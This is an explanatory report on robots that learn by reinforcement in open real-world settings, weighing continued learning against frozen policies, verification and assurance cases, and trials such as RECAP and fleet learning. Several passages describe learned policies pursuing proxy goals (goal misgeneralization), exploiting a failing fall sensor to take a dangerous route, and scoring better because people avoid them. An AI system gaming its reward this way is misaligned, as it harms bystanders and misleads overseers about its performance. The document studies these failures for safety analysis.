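# Training AI systems in open real-world environments and verifying what they learn

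## What it means to learn in an open environment, and to verify it

Some AI systems learn part of their behaviour by acting in the physical world. A robot arm can get better at lifting objects by lifting them, and a four-legged robot can adjust its walk to the floor under it. Such a system's policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In current robots the policy is usually a neural network, sometimes with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers cannot predict what the robot will do next by reading those numbers, so trust in the robot has to rest on tests, records, proofs, or an argument that combines them.

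Trust in an AI system is harder to justify in an open environment, meaning one where nobody can list every possible situation in advance and where conditions can change while the system works. A courtyard with students, dogs, rain and a caretaker who moves the benches is open, while a fenced factory cell is nearly closed.

### Three sources of learned behaviour

A robot can learn from a fixed dataset, such as recordings of people steering it by remote control. Nothing breaks while it learns, but the recordings don't show the results of actions that nobody took. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the key difficulties of the approach, because the trained policy may encounter combinations of situation and action that the dataset barely covers.

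A simulator, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings would move, removes that limit. The robot can try anything there, and a million falls take only computing time. But the program is always somewhat wrong. According to *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), simulators are fairly accurate for walking but often poor for tasks with a lot of physical contact or complicated visual scenes.

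A system that acts in the real world encounters real physics by definition, but learning this way is slow, because the real world can't be sped up, and it wears out hardware. In the experiments by As and colleagues, a person had to return the robot to its starting point after every attempt. They report that most robot systems that use reinforcement learning still do all of their learning in a simulator or from recorded demonstrations.

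### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy by trying actions and adjusting to the reward that follows, a numerical signal of success or failure. For example, a delivery robot learning to cross a wet courtyard gets observations from its cameras and wheel sensors. The policy, a neural network, turns each observation into an action, such as a wheel speed and a steering angle. The robot moves and receives a reward based on what happens. It gains points for reaching the far door, loses a few for each second it takes, and loses many for falling over. A policy update then makes a small change to the network's numbers so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. This loop repeats thousands of times.

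The system learns to increase the expected sum of its future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

The sizes of the rewards can change which route a robot learns to take. Suppose it gains 10 points for arriving, loses 0.1 for each second and loses 50 for a fall. The direct line over wet stone takes 20 seconds and ends in a fall one time in ten. The covered way round the edge takes 40 seconds and ends in a fall one time in a hundred. Ignoring γ, and counting the full time for every crossing, the direct line is worth 9 − 5 − 2 = 2 points on average and the covered way 9.9 − 0.5 − 4 = 5.4, so the robot learns to go round. If the designer had set the penalty for a fall at 5 points instead of 50, the direct line would be worth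 6.5 and the covered way 5.85. The same learning procedure, working perfectly, would then produce a robot that takes the direct line and falls on about one trip in ten.

Learning also requires exploration. A robot that only repeats its current best guess never discovers the covered way, so many methods make it act at random some of the time. Schoellig and colleagues show the effect with a simulated cart that learns to balance a pole. Its performance during training is erratic and can get worse before it gets better. They add that the standard methods of this family need very large amounts of data and don't guarantee safety. A robot learning this way in a courtyard, rather than a simulator, could injure someone.

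### Where it learned, and whether it is still learning

Where a robot learned its behaviour is independent of whether it keeps learning in use. A frozen system has a policy that was learned earlier and does not change between releases. A continuing learner keeps updating its policy from its own experience after deployment. Either kind of system can have learned from any of the three sources.

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. Both are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One, π*0.6, improves from rollouts, which are recorded attempts at a task by a policy acting on its own. Robots collect attempts, then developers train on them and release a new version. The model is frozen between versions, even though some of its skill came from real-world practice.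 Wang and colleagues built the other, in which sixteen two-armed robots shared one policy while working at eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. Their rollouts went to a central learner, along with any interventions, the moments when a person takes over and shows the correct action. The learner kept updating the policy and periodically sent new copies to the robots as they worked.

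The boundary between a frozen system and one that keeps learning blurs when releases come often. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, describe self-driving cars as a case of adaptation through developers, in which engineers use data from many identical cars to retrain the software and issue a new version. For verification, the time between versions probably matters less than whether anyone tests the new policy before it acts. A fleet that updates every night, with a serious test before each update, is closer to a frozen system than one that updates once a month with no test.

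### Distribution shift

Whatever the source, the situations a system learned from will differ from those it now meets, which is called distribution shift. Sometimes the world changes, as when the first frost arrives in the courtyard. Sometimes the system moves from a simulator to the real world, and As and colleagues separate two effects of this move. A familiar action in a familiar position can have a different result, because real tyres do not grip like simulated ones. Those different results can then carry the robot into positions it rarely saw in training, where its policy is weakest.

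A shift in the environment does not always harm performance. Holder and colleagues report on a programme run from 2019 to 2023 by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which evaluators changed the rules of games and other tasks partway through without warning. Some systems coped without adapting, because their method did not depend on the detail that had changed. So knowing that an environment is open is not enough to decide whether a system should keep learning, and there are arguments on both sides.

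### Verification, validation and the assurance case

Verification is checking that a system meets a stated requirement, and validation is checking that the requirement is the right one for the real use. In its systems engineering handbook, NASA separates them with two questions: "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" If the requirement for the courtyard robot is to cross within sixty seconds without touching anyone, we can verify it with a stopwatch and a bump sensor. During validation, we might then find that the robot passes so close to people that they stop walking and wait for it, which the requirement doesn't rule out.

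Engineers gather the results in an assurance case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The 2011 ISO/IEC standard requires a top-level claim, a systematic argument for it, the evidence, and the underlying assumptions. For the courtyard, the claim might be that the robot can cross unattended on weekdays, the evidence might be braking tests on wet stone, and one assumption might be that the stone never freezes. The standard does not set requirements for the quality of these parts, so a weak case can satisfy it. Even a strong case holds only within its assumptions. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Assured Autonomy*, from a series of expert workshops, that assurance depends on context and is never established once and for all.

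### Why open settings strain verification

The requirement a system is verified against is nearly always incomplete. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that safety requirements are scattered across regulations, procedures, incident reports and unspoken expectations, and that a phrase like "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until someone specifies the context. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, give the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Without assumptions about the surroundings, a program that builds controllers from such specifications has to allow for walls that move and hit the robot, so it reports that no possible robot meets the requirement. Someone has to add that walls don't move, which people leave out of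 the document because it is obvious to them.

There are also too many situations to test, and nobody knows them all. Ten conditions in the courtyard, such as light, wetness and crowding, with five levels each, make 9,765,625 combinations. Testing them all at a minute per crossing would take nearly nineteen years without a break, and would cover only the conditions someone had thought of. The DARPA programme put a firewall between the people who built the systems and the people who invented the surprises, on the reasoning that designers cannot be surprised by a test they wrote themselves. This is a fair test of surprise in general, but it still samples only from what the evaluators could imagine.

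Finally, a system may change after it has been tested. NASA's handbook says that engineers perform the verification programme once, however many units they build, "as long as the design doesn't change". That condition routinely fails for a system that keeps learning. If the courtyard robot learns to handle ice, the same update may erase what it knew about rain, a loss known as catastrophic forgetting, and last month's rain tests would no longer show how it behaves. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that existing industry standards assume a fixed sequence of requirements, design, testing and then use. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, want checks to continue during operation for systems whose function evolves. Zheng and colleagues would go further and keep the assurance case itself open, so that evidence from use can strengthen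 or overturn its claims. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists the verification of systems that learn their behaviour as an area with many open problems.

A frozen system escapes only this last difficulty, and only between releases. Its requirement is just as incomplete and its courtyard just as open.

### Performing well and learning what was meant

Suppose the robot gets through a whole autumn without a fall. Its designers meant it to learn to avoid slippery ground, but because rain darkens stone, it may have learned to avoid dark stones instead. The two rules produce the same path all autumn. In January, the robot drives onto pale stone covered in clear ice.

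Unlike the badly set penalty for a fall, the reward here is right, but the experience fits two rules equally well. The classic demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character must run past obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin sat at the end of every training level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the program ran skilfully to the end of the level and left the coin behind. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found a simple fix: placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the program to find it anywhere. But this fix depends on knowing to vary the coin's position, and in an open environment people don't know what to vary.

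Real robots show the same fault. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, set up six table-top scenes with several objects in reach and changed only the object named in the instruction. The model π0.5 picked up the old object in 74.2 percent of trials and the requested one in 5.8 percent. For GR00T N1.7, another vision-language-action model, the figures were 90.8 and 3.3 percent. In many robot datasets a given scene nearly always comes with the same task, so the scene alone is enough to predict what to do. Language still affected the models. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success on one set of simulated tasks from 98.0 to 11.7 percent. A simple classifier could also identify the newly requested object from the network's internal activity, but that information rarely determined which object the arm went for.

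*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that models scoring above 90 percent on LIBERO, a standard simulated test, mostly did far worse, often scoring zero, when objects were moved or tasks changed slightly. The original success rates hid this because the test tasks were nearly identical to the training tasks. One model still reached for the target bottle's usual place after the bottle had been removed.

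All of these robot policies were frozen during testing, so the results do not show how a robot that kept learning would perform. More practice might correct the false rule if it includes a case where the two rules conflict. A robot that crosses the same courtyard every day could go a long time without encountering such a case.

### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a system that learned in the open deserves trust, and each could in principle settle something different.

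- Arguments for and against continued learning can identify which risks each choice carries and which facts would decide between them.
- A controlled trial can establish that practice raised a robot's success rate on the tasks and in the conditions tried.
- Field records can show how a system held up over months of real weather and use, at that site and with the versions that ran there.
- A single documented failure can refute a claim that something never happens. It cannot give the rate.
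- A mathematical proof can cover every situation inside its model of the world, including those nobody tested. A run-time monitor, which watches the system at work and triggers a safe response when a limit is near, can check whether the world still fits the model.
- Counting trials can put an upper limit on the failure rate at a stated confidence, provided the trials resemble real use and the policy stays the same.
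- Trained animals are a long precedent for relying on learners that nobody can read from the inside, and the probe tests used on them can separate the intended lesson from an accidental cue.
- Regulators' rules fix what an authority will accept before a changing system goes into use. Whether that evidence is enough is a separate matter.

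## Arguments for and against letting a system keep learning

In *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the mathematician Alan Turing considered letting a machine learn out in the world and decided against it. He imagined replacing the parts of a man with machinery such as television cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside, which he noted would put ordinary citizens in serious danger. He thought this method was probably a sure way to get a thinking machine, but far too slow. He turned instead to a "brain" with hardly any body, which could work on games, languages, cryptography and mathematics.

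People still argue about what a system can learn only in the real world and who gets hurt while it learns.

### The argument from size

The modern case for continued learning starts from the claim that the world is too big to learn in advance. Khurram Javed, then a doctoral student at the University of Alberta, called this the big world hypothesis in a talk summarised in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023). He later wrote it up with Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Their definition, quoted in the thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many decision problems the system is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, so it can neither perceive the whole state of the world nor store the best action for every situation.

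Javed and Sutton argue that the problem will persist as computers grow, because the world grows too. Cheaper computing brings sharper sensors, which pick up more detail for the system to predict, and fills the world with more complicated machines. For example, we can predict a beginner at Go by treating the moves as almost random, but to predict AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go and chess program, we would need a model of AlphaZero.

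A system that can't store a good answer for everywhere may do better to store one for where it is now and keep replacing it. Suppose the courtyard robot has room for a single number, its estimate of grip. Stone has a grip of 0.8 and wet grass 0.3, and the robot takes 100 measurements on each in turn. The best fixed estimate is 0.55, which is always wrong by 0.25. A learner that moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new measurement is wrong by 0.5 when it first rolls from stone onto grass, then by 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256. From the fifth measurement on, it is more accurate than the fixed estimate. Its mean squared error is about 0.007, a ninth of the fixed estimate's 0.0625.

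This result depends on the ground staying the same for a while. If the surface alternated at every measurement, the learner would always be adjusting to the previous surface, and its average error would be 0.077, worse than the fixed number's. The result also depends on the robot's limited sensing and memory. A robot with a camera that can tell stone from grass and room to store two numbers could be frozen and make no error. Even when the learner has the lower average error, it does worse than the fixed number for the first four measurements on grass, when it overestimates its grip.

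These systems may not always be small relative to what they have to do. The thesis contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, who think neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. Their evidence is that the internal representations of large vision and language models are becoming more alike. If they are right, a good enough simulator of the world may be possible. The thesis leaves open which hypothesis is right, but predicts that the world will stay big relative to these systems in the short run.

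Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, try to settle by proof whether a system should keep learning. They model the learner as a small program running inside a larger computation that represents the environment. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that all follow the same simple rule. The learner occupies a finite part of the grid, so it is always smaller than its environment, however much memory it has. In this setting, any learner that stops learning does worse than it could.

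But the learner's goal here is "interactivity", roughly its ability to keep changing its behaviour in ways it can learn to predict. In the experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues measure this as the reduction in prediction error compared with a baseline that stops learning, so a system that stops can't score above zero. A delivery robot's goal is to deliver, and the proof doesn't show that it would make fewer deliveries if it stopped learning. Deep nonlinear networks, the kind that robots use, also struggled to sustain interactivity in the experiments.

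### The argument from data

If the world is too big for any fixed dataset, a system will eventually use up the data people can give it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that useful human data is already running out in mathematics, coding and science, and that a system that keeps improving soon outgrows any fixed method of generating synthetic data. They add that data from the system's own interactions gets richer as the system improves.

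Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the measured consequences of a system's actions in the world. Today an expert often judges an action before anyone sees its result. For a cake recipe, Silver and Sutton would prefer a report from someone who has eaten the cake to an expert's opinion. A system that learns only from the expert's judgments can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues.

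Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Feedback in an open real-world environment is noisier than a proof checker's, and failures there can cause harm, whereas a failed proof does not. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing programs never moved from simulation to reality, and their case rests on the expectation that newer systems will.

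The main advocates also have a commercial stake. Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build a system that learns everything from its own experience, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by the company's investors Huang and Lin. Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab with a similar aim.

### What changes after release

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, make a narrower claim that engineers can check case by case. They call a deployment "measurable" if the system has limited capacity and resources but still receives a trustworthy reward signal after release. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. In the factory, instruments can score everything it does, while in a home the feedback is sporadic at best. The courtyard robot is somewhere in between, since it can detect when it has reached the door but probably not when it has frightened someone.

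They name four sources of change after release. Some of their examples are digital, but each has a physical form:

- The system's own actions change its surroundings. When Lyft's learning system sends a driver to a rider, it changes which cars are free for the next request. A courtyard robot that takes the same line over the grass every day will eventually be driving through mud.
- Outside dynamics change. Seasons turn and hardware ages. A factory arm that repeats one task seems to work in a fixed world, but its joints wear and its accuracy drifts. Behdin and colleagues also simulated a pendulum with a rusting joint, on which a fixed policy failed as friction built up and a continuing learner kept going.
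- Goals evolve. After a complaint, the university may tell the robot to keep two metres away from people instead of one. Nothing physical has changed, but yesterday's good crossing is now a bad one.
- Novelty appears. A film crew lays cables across the path. The worst cases are rare and very costly events that a system treats as impossible because it has never met one.

Behdin and colleagues conclude that in a measurable deployment the best system never stops learning. This is nearly true by definition given their premises, so the argument depends on the premise that no policy the system can reach is good enough to keep. They accept that this premise sometimes fails. A computer has solved checkers, and further learning would add nothing. A courtyard robot that stays within acceptable limits for its whole service life doesn't need to keep learning either, even if a slightly better policy exists.

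They also accept that periodic retraining is a way of continuing to learn, but object that people, rather than the system, decide when and how it happens. How much this matters depends on how quickly conditions change. Suppose the courtyard robot makes 1,000 crossings a week, and wear adds five failures a week for each week since the last release. With a release every T weeks, wear causes an average of 5T/2 failed crossings a week. If the burden of testing a release is equivalent to 40 failed crossings, testing adds the equivalent of 40/T a week. The total is lowest at T = 4, when wear and testing each contribute 10 a week. If wear were ten times faster, the best interval would be about nine days, and if nothing changed, there would be no reason to retrain. Engineers can measure both the rate of wear and the burden of testing. But this calculation treats all failures as interchangeable, so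 it can't include injuries.

### What animals do

Animals show that continued learning in an open world is possible. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that children, unlike current models, choose what to pay attention to and what to learn, and switch between watching, trying, listening and imagining as the situation demands. A toddler with a new toy, for example, may bang it about or copy another child. Engineers make those choices for AI models by collecting the data and fixing the order of training, and the paper says that a model in use learns "essentially *nothing*". That is a little too strong now, since Wang and colleagues' robots kept learning while they worked, but people still chose the tasks and stepped in with corrections.

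Dupoux and colleagues don't expect bigger training sets to solve the problem, because real life always contains rare cases and keeps changing. But they acknowledge that learning by action takes many attempts and needs a well-specified reward, which natural settings rarely provide.

Their examples also show how much protection young animals have. Babies start out short-sighted, with muscles that move together, so they have fewer things to get wrong, and they roll and crawl before they walk. A toddler who falls over rarely hurts anyone else. A robot that learned to walk at full size and strength would lack this protection unless its designers built it in.

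Animals, including humans, can also lose abilities as they adapt. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and become worse at telling monkey faces apart.

### Learning in simulation instead

Many roboticists would have systems do their trial and error in simulation rather than in the real world. This protects people and hardware. Simulated experiments are also easier to repeat, according to *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021), which draws on experience at Google.

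In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts from the history of language models that simulation will win. Developers first trained these models to imitate text, which made them confidently wrong, because a confident guess usually resembles the right answer more than an admission of ignorance does. Developers then added reinforcement learning in artificial practice environments, where the model's score depends on the result, and Vedder credits this with removing most of the problem. He expects robots to go the same way, with large-scale imitation followed by practice in a conventional simulator based on real scenes. He cites GPT-6 Astra as a sign that robotics is following language, because it trained partly on first-person video and recordings of remote-controlled robots and could do basic robot tasks without training for them specifically.

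Vedder and Sutton both think imitation is not enough, and Vedder's argument relies on Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which holds that methods that scale with computation beat methods built on human knowledge. They disagree about where the trial and error should happen.

In Sequoia's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton replies that any simulation is "microscopic" beside the real world, and doubts that one could capture the friction and wear in a particular robot's motors. When the interviewer points out that several new self-driving companies trained mostly in simulation, Javed asks how many engineers it took to build the simulator and repeatedly find and fix its errors. He would rather have a system learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

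This is a good argument about cost but a weaker one about safety, because engineers who repair a simulator can test the new policy before the public encounters it. Whether simulation is good enough probably varies by task. Simulators are more accurate for walking than for contact, which would favour Vedder's position for walking and Sutton's for handling objects. Zhang and Anwar, in *From Generalists to Specialists*, argue for a combination in which a general robot model learns broad skills from large datasets and then practises a particular task in the real world.

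### Testing once and recalling

Behdin and colleagues state the objection that fixed policies are safer because engineers can test them exhaustively, catalogue their failures and put limits on their performance. Engineers cannot test a policy exhaustively in an open environment, where even ten conditions gave nearly ten million combinations. A fixed policy's main advantage is that the version in the courtyard is the one that passed the test. If it causes an accident, the maker can reproduce the fault, find every robot with that release and put them all back on the previous one.

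If a system that keeps learning causes an accident, its policy may have changed by the time anyone investigates. Restoring an earlier copy also discards anything useful the system has learned since. Behdin and colleagues advise engineers to treat saved copies of the policy as evolving rather than as versions, which would make a recall harder, but they also advise keeping a fallback policy ready and monitoring for safety throughout.

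Supporters of continued learning mainly reply that freezing a system isn't safe either, because a fixed policy gets worse as the world changes. That's right, but changes in the world are easier to notice than harmful changes in the system. For example, a caretaker can see frost on stone, but nobody can tell from a million changed weights that a robot has started cutting corners. Updates can also make a network lose skills it learned earlier, known as catastrophic forgetting, and perhaps nobody will think to retest the lost skill.

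### Poisoned and misread feedback

A system that keeps learning can also be misled by faults in its reward signal, and Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a failing sensor can corrupt that signal. In the courtyard example, with a penalty of 50 points for a fall, the direct line over wet stone was worth 2 points on average and the covered way 5.4, so the robot took the covered way. Suppose the sensor that detects falls wears out and misses four falls in five. A robot that falls still doesn't earn the points for arriving, but it rarely receives the penalty. The direct line now seems to be worth 6 points and the covered way 5.8, so a robot that is still learning switches to the dangerous route. A frozen robot with the same broken sensor would keep taking the covered way.

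Accurate feedback can also mislead. If people dislike the robot so much that they stop using the courtyard, complaints fall and crossings get faster, so its measured performance improves. Behdin and colleagues limit their thesis to deployments where the signal exists "and can be trusted", so in an open environment someone has to keep checking that the signal is still reliable.

### Does learning in the world make a system safer?

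Silver and Sutton argue that continued learning can have safety benefits as well as risks. They acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when systems act alone for long periods, and that moving away from human data may make systems harder to interpret. But a learning system might adapt when hardware breaks or society changes, which a fixed system can't do. They add that it could also detect when it is causing concern or distress and change its behavior. That would require feedback from the people affected. If only customers rate a delivery robot, for example, it gets no rating from a pedestrian who had to jump out of its way.

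Silver and Sutton also argue that trial and error can correct a badly chosen reward. In the thought experiment about a machine that maximises paperclips, they suggest that signs of human concern could lead to a change in the reward before the machine uses up all the Earth's resources. This works if the concern comes before the harm, and they admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

In the courtyard example, a system that keeps learning can cause several harms before it corrects itself. Suppose the direct line has been dry and safe, so the robot estimates its value at 8 points. Then the stone gets slippery, and one crossing in ten ends in a fall. The true value is now 2, while the covered way is still worth 5.4. If the robot moves its estimate one percent of the way towards each result, the estimate will take about 57 crossings, on average, to drop below 5.4. By then the robot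 will have fallen about six times. If it moves its estimate ten percent of the way, a single fall is enough to make it switch. But then one fall on the covered way, where falls happen once in a hundred crossings, would send it back to the slippery stone.

Rare harms are harder to learn to avoid, because a system may get no evidence of them until one happens. If a robot seriously injures someone once in 10,000 crossings and makes 1,000 crossings a week, it will run for ten weeks on average before the first injury. A system can learn to avoid a harm it hasn't caused only if it gets some other warning, such as a near miss, a simulated accident or a person taking over in time.

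The last claimed safety benefit is that physical experience takes time, which may naturally slow self-improvement. It also delays the discovery of faults. Companies can reduce the delay by running many robots at once, but then a bad update to a shared policy reaches all of them.

Silver and Sutton seem to be right about common, minor harms, such as blocked doorways and scraped paint, where the system gets plenty of feedback and nobody minds much if it needs several attempts. But a system that learns from consequences can learn to avoid a rare, serious harm only after someone has suffered it.

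### Which premises are empirical

Observations cannot settle all of this dispute. Lewandowski and colleagues' result is a theorem about their own model, so no robot trial could refute it. How many accidents are acceptable in return for a better robot is a question of values, and the people who cross the courtyard may answer it differently from the people who sell the robot. But most of the premises that divide the two sides are empirical, and different observations bear on each.

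| Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|
| No frozen policy within reach is good enough | Run a larger frozen policy beside a continuing learner at the same site for months |
| Changes last long enough for the system to adapt to them | Compare how long each change lasts with how many attempts the system needs |
| The reward still measures what people care about | Check recorded falls and contacts against video, and ask passers-by |
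| Warning signs come before serious harm | Count near misses and interventions in the weeks before each accident |
| A simulator with engineers to repair it can cover the task | Count the new kinds of failure on real robots after each round of repairs |

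## Controlled trials of robots that improve by practice

Robots learned from real-world practice well before the current models. In 2018, Google's QT-Opt learned to grasp from more than 580,000 attempts by real robot arms, and it then succeeded in 96 percent of grasps on new objects. Two systems from 2022 needed far less practice. DayDreamer got a four-legged robot to roll off its back, stand up and walk within about an hour, and A Walk in the Park got one walking in about 20 minutes. These robots started with little or no prior training and learned short, basic skills.

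More recent trials start with a vision-language-action model that can already do a job some of the time, and measure how much practice improves it. *π*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's announcement of its method, explains why a model trained only on demonstrations tends to keep succeeding only some of the time. A small mistake, such as closing the gripper slightly off centre, puts the robot in a situation that the demonstrations barely cover, where it is likely to make a bigger mistake, and so on until the attempt fails. The robot's own attempts include many of these situations.

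To measure the effect of practice, an experimenter has to count successes with and without it, under the same definition of success.

### RECAP: learning from good and bad attempts

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π*0.6*, describe the company's method, RECAP. They start with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. For each new job, such as making espresso, they train it further on demonstrations of that job and then let it work. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes intervenes by remote control. The model then trains on all the recordings, old and new. Amin and colleagues ran one or two of these cycles, which they call iterations, for each job.

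The reward is the same for every job. The robot gets −1 for each time step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt, and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. RECAP doesn't discount later rewards, so at any point in a successful attempt, the remaining rewards add up to minus the number of steps left.

A second, smaller neural network, the value function, learns to predict this sum from the camera images and the instruction. It learns from what happened in the recordings, so it estimates how much longer the job usually takes whoever made them, rather than how much longer a perfect robot would take.

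With a reward like this, it is hard to work out which action deserves the credit or blame. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. Picking it up at a bad angle may make it hard for the robot to lock it into the machine many seconds later.

RECAP deals with this by calculating the advantage of each action, which is how much better things went than the value function expected:

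advantage = (rewards over the next N steps) + (value after those steps) − (value now)

After the initial training, N is 50. The arms take 50 commands a second, so this covers one second of movement.

Suppose the value function predicts that the espresso robot has 3,000 steps, or one minute, to go, so the current value is −3,000. Over the next second, the robot receives 50 rewards of −1.

- If the robot takes hold of the portafilter neatly and the new prediction is 2,900 steps, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50. The robot has gained a second on its usual pace.
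- If the new prediction is 2,950 steps, the advantage is 0, because the robot did just what the value function expected.
- If the robot takes hold at a bad angle and the new prediction is 3,200 steps, the advantage is −50 − 3,200 + 3,000 = −250. The grasp has cost five seconds, and the calculation assigns that cost to the grasp, before anything has visibly gone wrong.

If the penalty for failure is equivalent to 10,000 steps, a grasp that raises the predicted chance of failure by ten percentage points lowers the advantage by roughly another 1,000.

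### From advantage to behaviour

RECAP then reduces the advantage to a yes-or-no label. During training, the model receives "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before each recorded action, so it learns what both kinds of action look like. When the robot is deployed, the model always receives "Advantage: positive", which steers it towards the better actions in its training data. This lets the model learn from bad attempts, which other methods discard or give little weight.

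The label depends on a threshold, which Amin and colleagues set separately for each job. According to the paper's first version, *π*0.6* (2025), they usually set it so that about 40 percent of the robot's own recordings count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts they allowed only about 10 percent, because the robot was already reliable at this but slow. "Positive" is therefore relative to the current recordings, and an action labeled positive when the robot is clumsy might not be labeled positive two iterations later.

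Interventions always get the positive label, regardless of how the value function would have scored them. This assumes the person is right, much as some researchers treat a trainer's praise as an advantage signal. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over can be disruptive. They find corrections most useful for large mistakes, while the robot learns the finer points, including speed, from its own attempts.

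Each iteration starts both networks from the original pre-trained version, not from the previous iteration's. Amin and colleagues found that this avoids drift over repeated updates. It should also keep catastrophic forgetting from building up, since no version is trained from the one before. But RECAP mostly avoids the problem anyway because each job gets its own specialist model, so the model that makes espresso doesn't also have to be able to fold a shirt.

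### What practice added

The robots had two fixed arms and three cameras. The jobs, and the practice that went into each, were as follows.

| Job | Time limit for a success | Practice attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 unaided, in each of two iterations |
| Folding diverse laundry (11 kinds of item) | 500 seconds | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections |
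| Folding, labelling and stacking a cardboard box | 600 seconds | 600 unaided, 360 with corrections, in each of two iterations |

People judged each attempt against several quality criteria, which Amin and colleagues combined into a single success or failure. After practice, the success rate was above 90 percent on every task except diverse laundry, which they measured only on a button-up shirt, one of the hardest items. On diverse laundry and espresso, practice roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled throughput, the number of successes per hour. On T-shirts and shorts, the success rate was already near its maximum, but two iterations raised throughput by half. Box assembly got slower after the first iteration and then improved a lot in the second, so stopping after one would have led to the wrong conclusion.

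These gains are measured against a model trained only on demonstrations, so they combine the effects of corrections and unaided practice. On T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues separated the two by training a version on only the demonstrations and corrections. It did worse than the version that also learned from the robot's unaided attempts. They also tried two established learning methods on the same recordings, and neither improved much on the starting model. So at least on this task, the benefit depended on both the unaided attempts and how RECAP used them.

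Amin and colleagues also tested whether practice could remove a specific fault. They laid a T-shirt flat in a position from which the robot often folded it with the collar facing down, and counted only folds with the collar centred and facing up. After two iterations of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. They describe this as learning without any corrections, but the appendix to the paper's first version lists 658 correction episodes for this experiment and about 1,000 unaided ones. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the robot's own practice.

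In the best-known run, the robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break, according to the paper. The company's announcement gives the times as 5:30am to 11:30pm, which would be 18 hours. It also describes a robot folding 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home and another assembling 59 chocolate boxes in a factory. Unlike a short trial, these runs show that the system can keep working for hours. But they had no comparison robot, and running time doesn't measure how often the robot succeeded.

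The trial's main weakness as evidence about open environments is that Amin and colleagues collected the practice attempts and tested the robot in the same setting, the one where it would work. That is a sensible way to prepare a robot for one coffee machine, but it doesn't show how the robot would do at another café, or even how another robot of the same model would do at the same machine.

### Learning from a fleet's failures

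*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a trial in which up to 96 robots of the same model practised together and shared a single policy for each task. The tests used two robots that had contributed nothing to the practice. Yu and colleagues call the approach Collective Experience Learning.

The aim was for robots to practice without expert corrections. Initial training on demonstrations and operators' corrections raised each policy's average success rate over five tasks from 36.3 to 81.0 percent. The robots then practiced on their own, with operators only labelling each attempt and resetting the scene.

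The robots learn by imitating their own successes, and they use their failures to decide which successes to study:

1. When an attempt fails, the system takes about three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It leaves out the last third of a second, which may show only the aftermath.
2. It describes each moment of that clip by what the cameras saw and how the arms were positioned, and searches the recordings of successful attempts for stretches that look similar. A match can be up to twice as long as the clip, because a successful robot may have moved more slowly.
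3. It takes the ten best matches and adds a second of movement on either side of each one.
4. It makes the actions in those stretches more likely to come up in training. The policy never trains on the failed actions.

In one example, a robot packing a phone keeps adjusting the lid of the box until the lid topples. The search returns three recordings of other attempts that got the lid on, and the policy then trains more on lids.

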